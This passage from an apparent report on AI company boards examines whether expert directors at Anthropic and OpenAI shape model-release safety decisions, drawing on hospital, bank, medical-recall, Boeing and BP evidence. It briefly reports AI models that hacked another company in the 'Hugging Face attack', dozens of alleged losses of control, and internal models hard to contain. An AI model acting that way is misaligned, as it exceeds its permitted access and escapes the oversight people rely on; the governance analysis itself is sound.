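| Rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy | 24 February | Yes, for 11 days | No |
| Refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Late February | Yes, for about two weeks | No |
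| Restricted release of the first Mythos model | 7 April | Yes | No, joined a week later |
| Release of Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations only | 9 November | Yes | Yes |

The board has to approve changes to the policy, so it certainly took part in the first of these. The directors therefore knew that the new version dropped the promise about acceptable risk when they approved it. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, attributes the change to competitive pressure. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

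It is not known whether any director resisted or asked for something in return. The new policy added the rule on marginal risk, which gives the board and the trust a vote. A director who demanded that rule in exchange for a yes vote would have changed the policy in an important way, but if managers wrote the rule themselves, the board only approved a looser commitment. Liddell is unlikely to have shaped the text much, because a rewrite of that size takes longer than 11 days.

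The dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting serious consequences to limit the use of its models. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another made under a different law (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

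Dario Amodei led the refusal in public. The board's role is not established. If the directors simply agreed with him, they would fail the test, even though their support may have mattered a good deal, since a board that cared more about government sales could have told him to settle. Liddell had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, so his advice would have been useful, but dealing with an administration is a different skill from judging whether a model is safe.

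OpenAI's board faced a similar choice, but the company made the opposite decision and agreed to a deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Nakasone, a retired general, was on OpenAI's board, but it would be unfair to infer from the deal what he advised.

A week before Narasimhan joined its board, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its Mythos model, so he can't have introduced the idea as a director. In tests, the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers, according to The Conway Daily Sun, and Anthropic feared what criminals or hostile governments would do with it. The company gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. This resembles something a drug executive might recommend, because it is similar to approving a medicine only for particular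 patients.

Anthropic also said at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. That suggests managers did not need the board's formal approval under the policy, though they may well have consulted the directors about such an important release. In November, with Narasimhan on the board, the company similarly released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply to use. Narasimhan may have improved the details of that arrangement, but Anthropic had begun restricting access without him.

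### Models that neither company has released

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

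OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. It also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which the Hugging Face attack supports, since the models involved had not been released.

The employees' fears don't show how great the danger is, and "many" could mean a large share of the safety staff or a small share of all employees. Even so, a director could very clearly pass the test in the kind of situation the report describes, where the decisions are still open, employees disagree among themselves, and delay would be expensive.

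If the companies hold these models back, outsiders will again struggle to tell who was responsible, because managers who read the same test results as their staff might reach the same conclusion without the board's help.

### Why comparing before and after proves little

Comparing what OpenAI did before and after Vince and Vélez's appointments in 2026 is close to useless for judging their effect on safety decisions, because the company announced the appointments on 21 July, the same day it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Any cautious step it took afterwards could be due to the two directors, who are bankers used to supervision, or to managers who had just watched their models hack another company.

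Many other things changed in the same few months:

- In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.
- In September Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated critical for hacking, and California opened an investigation.
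- At the end of September OpenAI signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump.
- In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.
- In November Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began assessing models and safeguards from inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

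The government's June request changed a release without any new director being involved. If OpenAI had appointed a drug executive in May, some people would probably have credited that person with the change.

Growing caution can also lead a company to appoint a safety expert. OpenAI recruited Christiano after the attack. A company frightened by an incident may slow its training and look for a well-known safety expert in the same month, so the two would be correlated even if the expert had no influence on the company's decisions.

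The small number of releases makes it even harder to tell whether a new director changed safety decisions. Suppose a developer delayed one of its ten releases in the year before a director joined and three of ten in the year after. If those four delays had fallen at random among the 20 releases, at least three would have landed in the second year about 29 per cent of the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only if the developer delayed six of the ten later releases, since random timing would put at least that many in the second year about 3 per cent of the time. Even then, the cause could be that models become more dangerous every year.

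Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, asks whether the different legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic affect what they do, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". The companies do converge in some respects, since they all need enormous amounts of money. But the claim that they resolve every tension in favour of financial interest seems too strong. It is difficult to explain Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms that way, unless the company expected its reputation to earn more than the government would have paid. The three companies also differ in their founders, customers and models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a board, let alone of one director.

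Dated records would be much better evidence. If managers recorded their recommendation before the committee's review, and the committee recorded its reply, anyone with both documents could see what had changed. Drug companies already do this when they fix a trial's criteria in advance. An AI developer could publish such records a year later with the sensitive technical details removed. Until one does, Kolter's few sentences under oath remain the best evidence that outside directors have changed a model's release date.

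| Episode | Who decided | Board's part | Passes the test? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Four directors; staff and investors forced a reversal | Made the decision | Yes, but about who led the company, not about a model | Strong: a review and sworn testimony |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4o after hurried tests, May 2024 | Managers | Not established | Not shown | Weak: press accounts of employees' complaints |
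| Two formal requests to delay OpenAI models, by May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee asked and the company complied | Requested the delays | Yes, for the committee as a whole | Good that it happened; nothing on models, members, length or reasons |
| OpenAI continues tests before the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Managers | Unclear whether the committee knew of the warning signs | No | Good on the tests; none on the committee |
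| OpenAI slows and pauses training, August and September 2026 | Company leadership | Committee was to oversee the incident investigation; its part in the pauses is not established | Not shown | Weak: company statements |
| OpenAI releases Astra, September 2026 | Company leadership | Committee did not halt it; any review is not public | Not shown | Weak |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Company leadership, citing its researchers | Not established | Not shown | Fair on the researchers' role; none on the committee |
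| Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy, February 2026 | Managers proposed it and the board approved it | Approval, after consulting the trust | Not shown | Good that the board had to approve; none on what directors asked for |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Dario Amodei, in public | Not established | Not shown | Good on the refusal; none on the board |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Company leadership | Not established; Narasimhan had not yet joined | Not shown | Good on the timing; none on the board |

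## Studies of board expertise and safety in hospitals, medical devices and banks

AI developers have made too few release decisions for statistics to show whether expert directors improve them. Hospitals, banks and medical product makers have had expert directors for decades, and researchers can count the deaths, losses and recalls. Researchers have found that hospitals with more doctors on the board tend to provide better care, but that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks with more financial experts on the board tended to take more risk.

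Nearly all of these studies share a weakness. Companies choose their directors, and good candidates can choose between companies, so a safe company with an expert director may have been just as safe before the director arrived.

### How selection can mislead

Imagine 200 chemical companies. Half are careful and each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident per year. The other half are careless and each have a 10 per cent chance. Safety experts prefer to join careful companies, so 75 of the careful companies have an expert on the board, but only 25 of the careless ones do. Suppose also that these experts do nothing once they join.

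| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on the board | 75 | 25 | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 |
| No expert | 25 | 75 | 0.5 + 7.5 = 8 |

Each row has 100 companies, so experts appear to halve the accident rate even though they have no effect. If careless companies had recruited the experts instead, perhaps after a bad scare, the two totals would swap and experts would appear to double the rate. A study of AI developers could easily make this second mistake, because OpenAI recruited Christiano after the Hugging Face attack.

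Researchers can compare companies of the same size and type, but those companies may still differ in how careful they are, which is hard to measure. They can also compare each company with itself before and after its board changes, which removes any difference between companies that lasts throughout the study. This method still fails if a cautious new chief executive appoints an expert and repairs the plant in the same year. The best evidence comes from the rare cases where an outside event, such as a new law, forces a company to change its board.

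### Doctors on hospital boards

The best-known hospital study is *Clinicians on the board* (Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas, 2013). It uses data on the professional backgrounds of directors at English public hospital trusts from 2006 to 2009, with 240 annual observations. Doctors made up about 14 per cent of the average board, and nurses and other clinicians another 12 per cent. The researchers compared these shares with the quality rating, from 1 to 4, that the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, gave each trust.

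Increasing the share of doctors on a typical trust's board from 8 to 18 per cent, or by roughly one person on a board of 12, raised its predicted chance of the top rating from 22.8 to 30.2 per cent. Adding more nurses and other clinicians made no reliable difference.

Hospitals could game these ratings, so Veronesi and colleagues also looked at deaths. England's standardised mortality ratio compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for patients like its own, with 100 meaning the two are equal. The coefficients in the paper imply that one extra doctor on the board was associated with a ratio about 6 points lower. At a hospital with 1,500 expected deaths a year, that would be 90 fewer deaths. One director probably can't save 90 lives a year, so at least part of the gap is likely to reflect the kind of hospital that puts doctors on its board.

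The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that well-run trusts attract doctors to their boards. They used each trust's board in one year to predict its rating in the next, and a higher share of doctors still predicted a better rating. But a trust that had been well run for a decade would have attracted doctors in the earlier year as well. They also used the chief executive's background and the size of the population served to isolate differences in the share of doctors that were unrelated to quality. This method works only if a medically trained chief executive does not improve care directly. They found no such direct link, but only about one in ten of their observations had a doctor as chief executive.

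Two related studies of English hospital boards support different explanations for the link between directors' expertise and hospital performance. *Does clinical management improve efficiency?* found that trusts with more doctors on the board also got better ratings for managing money. Doctors have no obvious advantage in managing money, so this suggests that well-run trusts attract them. But in *Business Experts on Public Sector Boards*, Kirkpatrick, Vallascas and Veronesi found that business expertise on the board was associated with better finances but not with better care. If good trusts attracted impressive people of every kind, business expertise should have been associated with better care too. This makes it more plausible that expertise helps mainly in its own field.

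The review *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, which Veronesi co-wrote, concludes that the evidence overwhelmingly supports having clinicians in leadership, but acknowledges that there are relatively few studies. A later scoping review, *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?*, reports more varied results. Of the studies it lists, several found better care under medical leaders, one found no difference in mortality, patient experience or income, and another found lower mortality but worse finances.

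The 2013 study's biggest limitation for AI developers is that most of the clinicians in it were executives. English trusts must have a medical director and a nursing director on the board, who spend every working day in the hospital. They hear about a dangerous ward from colleagues long before it appears in a board paper. Vas Narasimhan knows a great deal about drug trials, but he sees Anthropic only at a few meetings a year. A developer's head of safety would be closer to a hospital's medical director in this respect, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put that person on its main board.

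### What hospital boards pay attention to

A board can also change what it discusses without changing its members. In 2010 Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein published a survey of board chairs from a sample of about 1,000 American nonprofit hospitals. Fewer than half of the chairs ranked quality of care among their board's top two priorities. Boards of hospitals with high quality scores were much more likely than boards of low-scoring hospitals to review quality regularly and to have had training in it. No chair of a low-scoring hospital thought their hospital was worse than a typical American one, and 58 per cent thought it was better.

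These chairs may have had medical knowledge, but they had no comparison with other hospitals. The same could happen at an AI developer whose directors see only its own test results. A drug executive on the board might ask how competitors' models did on the same tests, but a director from another background could also think to ask.

In a 2015 study of hospitals in the United States and England, Thomas Tsai and colleagues found that hospitals whose boards paid more attention to clinical quality had managers who monitored it better. Boards that used quality measures more effectively had managers who were better at setting targets and running operations. Well-managed hospitals also provided better care. A part-time board could plausibly affect patients through managers in this way, although good managers may also teach their boards to care about quality.

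The effect of a board's attention to quality is hard to separate from the effect of its medical expertise, because doctors may be the ones who put quality on the agenda. Veronesi and colleagues cite a survey of 490 American hospital chief executives, in which hospitals did better if their boards had a quality committee with strong leadership from doctors. They also cite research on 22 English health organisations, where clinicians' influence on the board varied widely and finance sometimes dominated the discussion. When finance dominates, a clinical expert on the board may have very little discussion of quality to respond to.

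*Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards*, which includes case studies of six English hospitals, describes how one director can keep a board's attention on quality. After a public inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital, boards had given quality higher priority, and this gave chief nurses a larger role. One of them described the job as "pricking the conscience of the board continuously". The statistics on hospital ratings show no reliable benefit from nurses on boards, so either those statistics don't capture this kind of influence or it matters less than it seems to the people on the board.

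### Female directors and recalls

No good study appears to have tested whether directors from regulated industries change how companies handle dangerous products. The closest substitute is a study of the number of women on boards, *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021), which examined 4,271 recalls of medical products by 92 listed American companies between 2002 and 2013. It is useful here because it measures a real safety decision, how long a company waits before withdrawing a defective product. Some of the timing data came from a senior FDA official, according to Lehigh University's *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards*, so the researchers did not have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

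Class I recalls are the most serious kind and involve defects that could kill or badly injure people. Companies with at least one woman on the board announced them 28 days sooner than companies with none, a 35 per cent reduction that implies a typical wait of about 80 days at companies with all-male boards. But Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) report in *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* that a single woman made no difference to the timing of these recalls. They came sooner only when a board had a second woman, and sooner still with a third.

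Companies with at least one woman on the board announced 120 per cent more recalls for less serious defects, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Female directors are quicker to recall defective medicinal products, finds study*. A company might be able to hide such defects from the regulator. The companies with women on the board may have had more defects, but it seems likelier that they were more willing to admit to them.

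Wowak and colleagues used a better method than the hospital studies, comparing each company with itself as its board changed. The result therefore cannot be due simply to careful companies having always had women on their boards. But some companies may have been becoming more careful, and so appointed women and improved their handling of complaints in the same few years. The researchers suggest that female directors care more about customers and about following the rules, but this is a hypothesis, because they did not observe any board meetings.

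The result makes it plausible that the make-up of a board can affect the timing of a safety decision that managers would normally make, and that a director who is the only one of their kind may not be enough when the decision is expensive. It is not evidence about drug executives. In November 2026, Narasimhan was the only Anthropic director with clear regulated-industry experience, while OpenAI had three such directors.

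### Financial experts and bank risk

After the 2008 crisis, many people blamed bank directors who did not understand what their banks were buying. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) tested this in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, using American banks and similar institutions with more than $1 billion in assets. Their sample included between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008. They counted the independent directors with financial expertise, who made up about a quarter of the total. More than a fifth of the institutions had none.

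Institutions with more financial experts among their independent directors were riskier. Their share prices were more volatile before the financial crisis and fell further during it. The average share lost about 40 per cent over 2007 and 2008, and a one-standard-deviation increase in expertise was associated with a further loss of 5 percentage points. After the researchers accounted for property loans and a few other differences, this association disappeared for the whole sample but remained for the larger banks. For those banks, the estimates imply that returns were 8 to 10 percentage points lower when experts made up 40 per cent of the independent directors rather than 20 per cent.

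The larger banks with more experts also had thinner capital, meaning less of the owners' money to absorb losses. But they had not made more property loans than other banks, so the experts do not seem to have steered them into the market that collapsed.

An invented example shows why an expert who does the job properly might favour risk. Suppose a bank has $100 million, of which $90 million belongs to depositors and $10 million to shareholders. It can make safe loans, which will certainly be worth $102 million at the end of the year, or risky ones, which have an even chance of being worth $120 million or $80 million.

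| | Loans worth | Depositors receive | Shareholders receive | Deposit insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $102 million | $90 million | $12 million | Nothing |
| Risky loans, good year | $120 million | $90 million | $30 million | Nothing |
| Risky loans, bad year | $80 million | $90 million | Nothing | $10 million |

The risky loans are worth $100 million on average, and the safe ones $102 million. But shareholders get an average of $15 million from the risky loans and only $12 million from the safe ones, because somebody else bears part of the loss in a bad year. A director who did not understand the loans might refuse the risky ones out of caution, while a financial expert could see that shareholders would gain and might feel obliged to agree to them.

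In a 2011 summary, Minton and colleagues offered this explanation alongside a simpler one, that experts are comfortable with complicated investments because they have seen so many. They had no test to distinguish the two. They also acknowledged that banks with an appetite for risk might have both appointed the experts and taken the risks. The version published in 2014, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, rules out one form of this possibility, in which a powerful chief executive picks experts to approve a risky strategy.

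"Financial expert" is also a broad label. Only 12 per cent of the experts were commercial bankers. Many others were finance chiefs of ordinary companies, fund managers or business professors who had never answered to a bank supervisor. The study therefore provides little evidence about career bankers like Robin Vince.

Later work doesn't settle the matter. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) studied 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009 and also found that banks with more expertise on their boards took more risk but didn't perform better. Members own these banks and can't sell their shares on a stock market, so the shareholder explanation fits them badly. The researchers instead attributed the risk-taking to overconfident entrepreneurs on the boards.

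Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, a study of 572 listed American banks between 2001 and 2014. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors set higher capital targets and returned to them faster after falling short. The effect was larger when regulators were paying closer attention and when the experts had more to lose. The longer period may explain some of the disagreement, since it includes several years of strict supervision after the financial crisis. If so, financial experts are good at achieving whatever their situation rewards, and regulators can change those rewards.

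### Risk staff and risk committees

Evidence about the people who work for the board is more encouraging. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored 72 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior, well-paid executive, and if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with financial experience.

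The researchers measured each bank's "tail risk", its average share price loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11 per cent lower tail risk during it. Comparing each bank with itself from 1995 to 2010 gave a similar figure, 13 per cent. Banks that became more cautious could have strengthened their controls and cut their risks at the same time, but the researchers ran further tests and concluded that this could not explain the whole result.

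Banks with more financially experienced directors had weaker risk management by this measure. Ellul and Yerramilli think banks treat directors' experience and internal controls as substitutes, and strengthen the controls when their directors lack experience. This possibility is worrying for AI developers, because a company with a distinguished safety committee, like OpenAI's, might feel excused from hiring staff to support it.

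They also found that banks are slow to learn. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than others in the following years. Such a lasting attitude to risk makes selection a serious problem.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something closer to an experiment by requiring large listed American banks to have a risk committee on the board. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) compared banks that had already set one up by choice with banks that did so only after the law. The banks forced to set one up did not become less risky, while those that had chosen to had lower tail risk afterwards, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Among the banks that had chosen to, those whose committees had more expertise in risk also had fewer bad loans and better returns for the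 risk they took.

One explanation is that a committee works only when the bank wants it to. Another is that banks that wanted a committee were already becoming more careful, and set one up as a result. Either way, a law that only requires a committee seems unlikely to achieve much. So the board-level committees in the AI companies' voluntary agreement with Trump will probably matter most at companies that would have had one anyway.

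Stulz and colleagues point out that risk is an imperfect measure of a committee's value, because a board that trusts its information might reasonably accept more risk. A good safety committee at an AI developer could likewise approve some models sooner, after finding that a feared danger was not real.

The researchers also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 19 financial companies, including 14 banks. Nearly all said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, often by telephone between meetings, and none described a chief executive getting in the way. They rated how often they disagreed with managers about risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). They spent over half of their meeting time on regulators' requirements. The chairs were describing their own work, so they may have made it sound better than it was. But if they are right, a committee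 can do most of its work through early conversations and rarely need to refuse anything, which would fit Zico Kolter's account of many questions and two formal requests for delay.

A board's risk practices may also matter more than its membership. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies after regulators raised their standards, found that banks whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed better and had lower tail risk. Deciding this in advance is similar to setting a drug trial's criteria before the results come in.

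Former regulators are a special case because they have worked for the agencies that approve and supervise companies. In 2017 Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster published a study of American financial firms that hired people from their regulators, including for posts below the board. The firms' measured risk fell in the quarter after such a hire. This is mildly encouraging for appointments like Ben Bernanke's, but three months is a short time for one person to change a large firm. Some of these firms had probably already decided to reduce their risks and hired someone who knew how regulators would want it done.

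### Why more reported breaches can be good news

Computer security is closer to AI than hospitals or banks are, but it is harder to study. Companies don't detect every break-in, and the public learns only about those they report. Researchers also often can't tell which directors understand computer security. In 2023 the US securities regulator dropped a proposal to make listed companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise.

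A 2016 study by Julia Higgs and colleagues found that listed American companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a security breach in a given year. Most of the difference came from companies with new committees, and it shrank as the committees became established.

Companies may have created the committees because they were already under attack, which is the selection problem again. A new committee may also lead a company to search harder for break-ins. Suppose one company suffers 100 break-ins and detects 80, while another suffers 150 and detects 30. If both report everything they detect, the first company will report nearly three times as many break-ins as the second, even though it suffered fewer.

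More honest reporting would also raise the number of known AI incidents. If a new director had persuaded OpenAI to publish all of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges, instead of 27, its reported total would have about tripled. Anyone judging directors by the number of reported incidents would have blamed the director for the increase, even though it came from better disclosure.

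### What could carry over to AI developers

These studies were possible because of conditions that AI developers mostly lack.

| Condition | In the studies | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar organisations | 72 banks, 92 makers of medical products, up to 102 hospital trusts in a year | A handful of frontier developers with very different owners and boards |
| Harms that people can count | Deaths, recalls, bad loans | Few serious incidents and no agreed way of counting them |
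| Records that a regulator collects or checks | Hospital ratings, recall data, bank filings | Mostly developers' own reports, though California now requires them to report critical safety incidents |
| A regulator that can intervene | Yes, in all three industries | Limited powers in the EU, and no power to block releases under the main American state laws |

The shortage of companies is the most serious of these. Suppose expert directors halved the yearly chance of a serious accident, from 8 per cent to 4. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 550 company-years with such directors and 550 without. If there were ten frontier developers, collecting that much data would take 110 years, and the objection about selection would still apply.

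In the hospital and medical product studies, someone outside the organisation checked the outcome, and in banking, expert directors brought more benefit when supervisors were stricter. AI developers have no comparable regulator, so an expert director there has less outside pressure to cite when arguing for a delay. With fewer other safeguards, that director might matter more, but the studies can't show this because none covers an industry without a regulator.

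The finding about bank experts should worry AI developers most, because its logic does not depend on banking. An AI company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, however many other people a model harms, so they too may gain from risks that are bad for society as a whole. A director who understands the technology and works for shareholders might therefore be more willing to approve a dangerous release than one who is nervous but understands less. In principle, the danger is greater at Anthropic, because its directors must weigh shareholders' interests even on safety, though the trust's power to choose directors should offset some of it.

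Some results should apply fairly well to AI developers because they concern how people share information. Directors are more useful when they can talk directly to the person in charge of risk, when that person is senior enough to resist colleagues, and when the board regularly compares its organisation with others. An AI developer could easily adopt all of these practices, whatever its directors' backgrounds.

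The recall study also suggests a better measure than counting disasters. Researchers could record the number of days between a developer's first warning of a problem and its decision to stop a test or withdraw a model. Warnings are much more common than disasters, so even a few companies might produce enough to study. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI resumed its test ten days after responders had linked the test to suspicious activity. By this measure, the delay was ten days at that point and still growing.

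## Lessons from the boards of Boeing, BP, Clovis and Theranos

Court records and accident investigations can sometimes show what an expert director knew on a particular day, or why that person didn't act, which statistics can't. Boeing, BP, Clovis Oncology and Theranos all had directors with impressive experience, some of it in industries that AI developers now recruit from, yet all four failed badly on safety or honesty.

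### The oversight duty

Much of what is known about the Boeing and Clovis boards comes from lawsuits by shareholders who accused the directors of failing in their oversight duty. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks and to respond to the warnings it produces. Lawyers call these lawsuits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark. Courts dismissed nearly all of them over the next two decades.

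*Marchand v. Barnhill* made such claims a more serious threat in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. Managers had received reports of contamination that never appeared in the board's minutes. The company argued that it had followed government food rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the directors had left the company's most important safety risk entirely to managers. The case went ahead and later settled for $60 million.

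### Boeing before and between the crashes

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, faulty readings from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing did not tell airline pilots the software existed until after the first crash.

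Boeing's board had plenty of experience in regulated industries. Robert Bradway ran the drug company Amgen, and Lynn Good ran Duke Energy, which operates nuclear power stations. Lawrence Kellner had been chief executive of Continental Airlines, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral who had commanded a nuclear submarine. All four had joined before the first crash.

Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Shareholders sued, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their case proceed in September 2021. As she described their complaint, it alleged that the board didn't regularly discuss safety either, that it followed the 737 MAX's costs and production schedule, and that employees' safety concerns had no reliable way of reaching the board.

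Boeing's directors had a warning after the first 737 MAX crash. Chief executive Dennis Muilenburg assured them that the plane was safe. They held their first call about the crash almost four weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own while the official ones continued. The planes kept flying until regulators grounded them after the second crash.

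Like Vas Narasimhan, who is now on Anthropic's board, Bradway was running a large drug company while serving as an outside director of another company. A drug executive would expect a trial to pause after unexplained deaths, but the court's account gives no sign that Bradway or any other director pressed to ground the planes.

### Boeing after the crashes

Boeing then tried most of the remedies that people now propose for AI developers. In 2019 the board created an Aerospace Safety Committee. The board also recruited John Richardson, who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme; David Joyce, a former head of General Electric's aviation business; and Stayce Harris, a former airline pilot and Air Force general.

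Shareholders won further changes in a settlement. At the approval hearing, recorded in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2022), their lawyer Joel Friedlander said that two directors already had expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety and that Boeing would add a third. Only independent directors could sit on the safety committee, which would receive reports at least twice a year on significant communications with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and on concerns that employees had submitted through internal channels. According to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, Boeing also agreed to a five-year ombudsperson programme to give employees another way to raise safety concerns.

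On 5 January 2024, less than two years after the settlement, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. Investigators told Michigan Public (2025) that any one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout, and they never established who had closed the panel.

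Nobody had filled in the required record of the door plug's removal, so no inspector checked the work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents. Its *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* attributes the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and to the FAA's failure to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with the same removal process. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* adds that the specialists who should have handled the plug were not at work when somebody closed it.

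Seven weeks after the blowout, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in 2020 reported on Boeing's safety culture. After more than 250 interviews, it found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. Isidore and Wallace (2024) reported in *Boeing news* that the panel did not find "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's descriptions of itself. Employees who checked the company's planes doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, Koenig (2024) wrote. The panel had no mandate to investigate particular accidents, so its report is evidence about Boeing's culture but not about the missing bolts.

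Fear of retaliation matters for a board committee because the committee's reports can include only concerns that somebody has raised. The door plug problem was even harder to catch because the main warning sign was a document that did not exist. A director would have had to ask how often workers removed parts without recording it. It is not publicly known whether anyone on the committee asked.

Boeing comes the closest to a before-and-after test of adding safety experts to a board, but it is a poor test. The first failure was in the plane's design and the second was a factory mistake, so a committee that had greatly improved the design process might still have missed the bolts. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers during the pandemic. The safest conclusion is that three expert directors, a dedicated committee and regular reports were not enough to prevent a serious failure within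 two years.

Boeing also made one of its most experienced outside directors chief executive, a job with far more power than a committee seat. David Calhoun, who had once run General Electric's aircraft engine business, was the board's lead outside director between the crashes and took over as chief executive in January 2020. He had been in charge for four years when the door plug failed, and he left later in 2024. The FAA limited how many 737 MAX planes Boeing could build each month. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, saw improvements under Calhoun's successor (Funk, 2025, *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off Boeing*), but the NTSB still asked for another independent review of the safety culture. Boeing (2025) reported that more than 1,000 employees were promoting its safety management system, double the earlier number, though this measures effort rather than safety.

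### BP's safety committee

BP's board already had a safety committee when the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010. The blowout killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. William Castell, who chaired the committee, had run GE Healthcare. Another member, Cynthia Carroll, was chief executive of the mining company Anglo American. In 2007 she had shut the world's largest platinum mine for several weeks after a series of deaths, at great cost to her company.

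The committee also had help from an independent expert, whose job was to monitor BP's five American refineries. BP appointed the expert after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005 and a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker told the board to pay more attention to the risk of fires, explosions and leaks. The expert reported directly to the board on BP's progress. BP did not appoint an equivalent expert for drilling until 2012.

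The fatal decisions at Macondo never reached the board. Laboratory tests had suggested that the cement meant to seal the well might be unstable. On the last day, supervisors on the rig misread a pressure test that showed the seal had failed. The presidential commission on the spill found that many of the choices that increased the risk also saved time, and that BP had no adequate system for checking whether they were safe. Engineers in Houston and supervisors on the rig made these choices within days or hours, while the committee met a few times a year.

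The committee could have asked in advance who was allowed to make such choices, and what would force them to stop. It would have needed the right measurements to see a problem. On the day of the blowout, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That was a good record on falls and crushed fingers, but it was almost no help in judging the risk of a blowout. The US Chemical Safety Board later criticised both companies for relying too much on this kind of measure.

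An AI developer's board could easily make BP's mistakes if it watched public releases more closely than internal tests.

After the spill, BP gave a central safety department authority to intervene in operations. It also recruited to its board Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, as Boeing director John Richardson later did. The new department was probably the more important change, because its staff could be present when engineers made decisions.

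### Clovis Oncology

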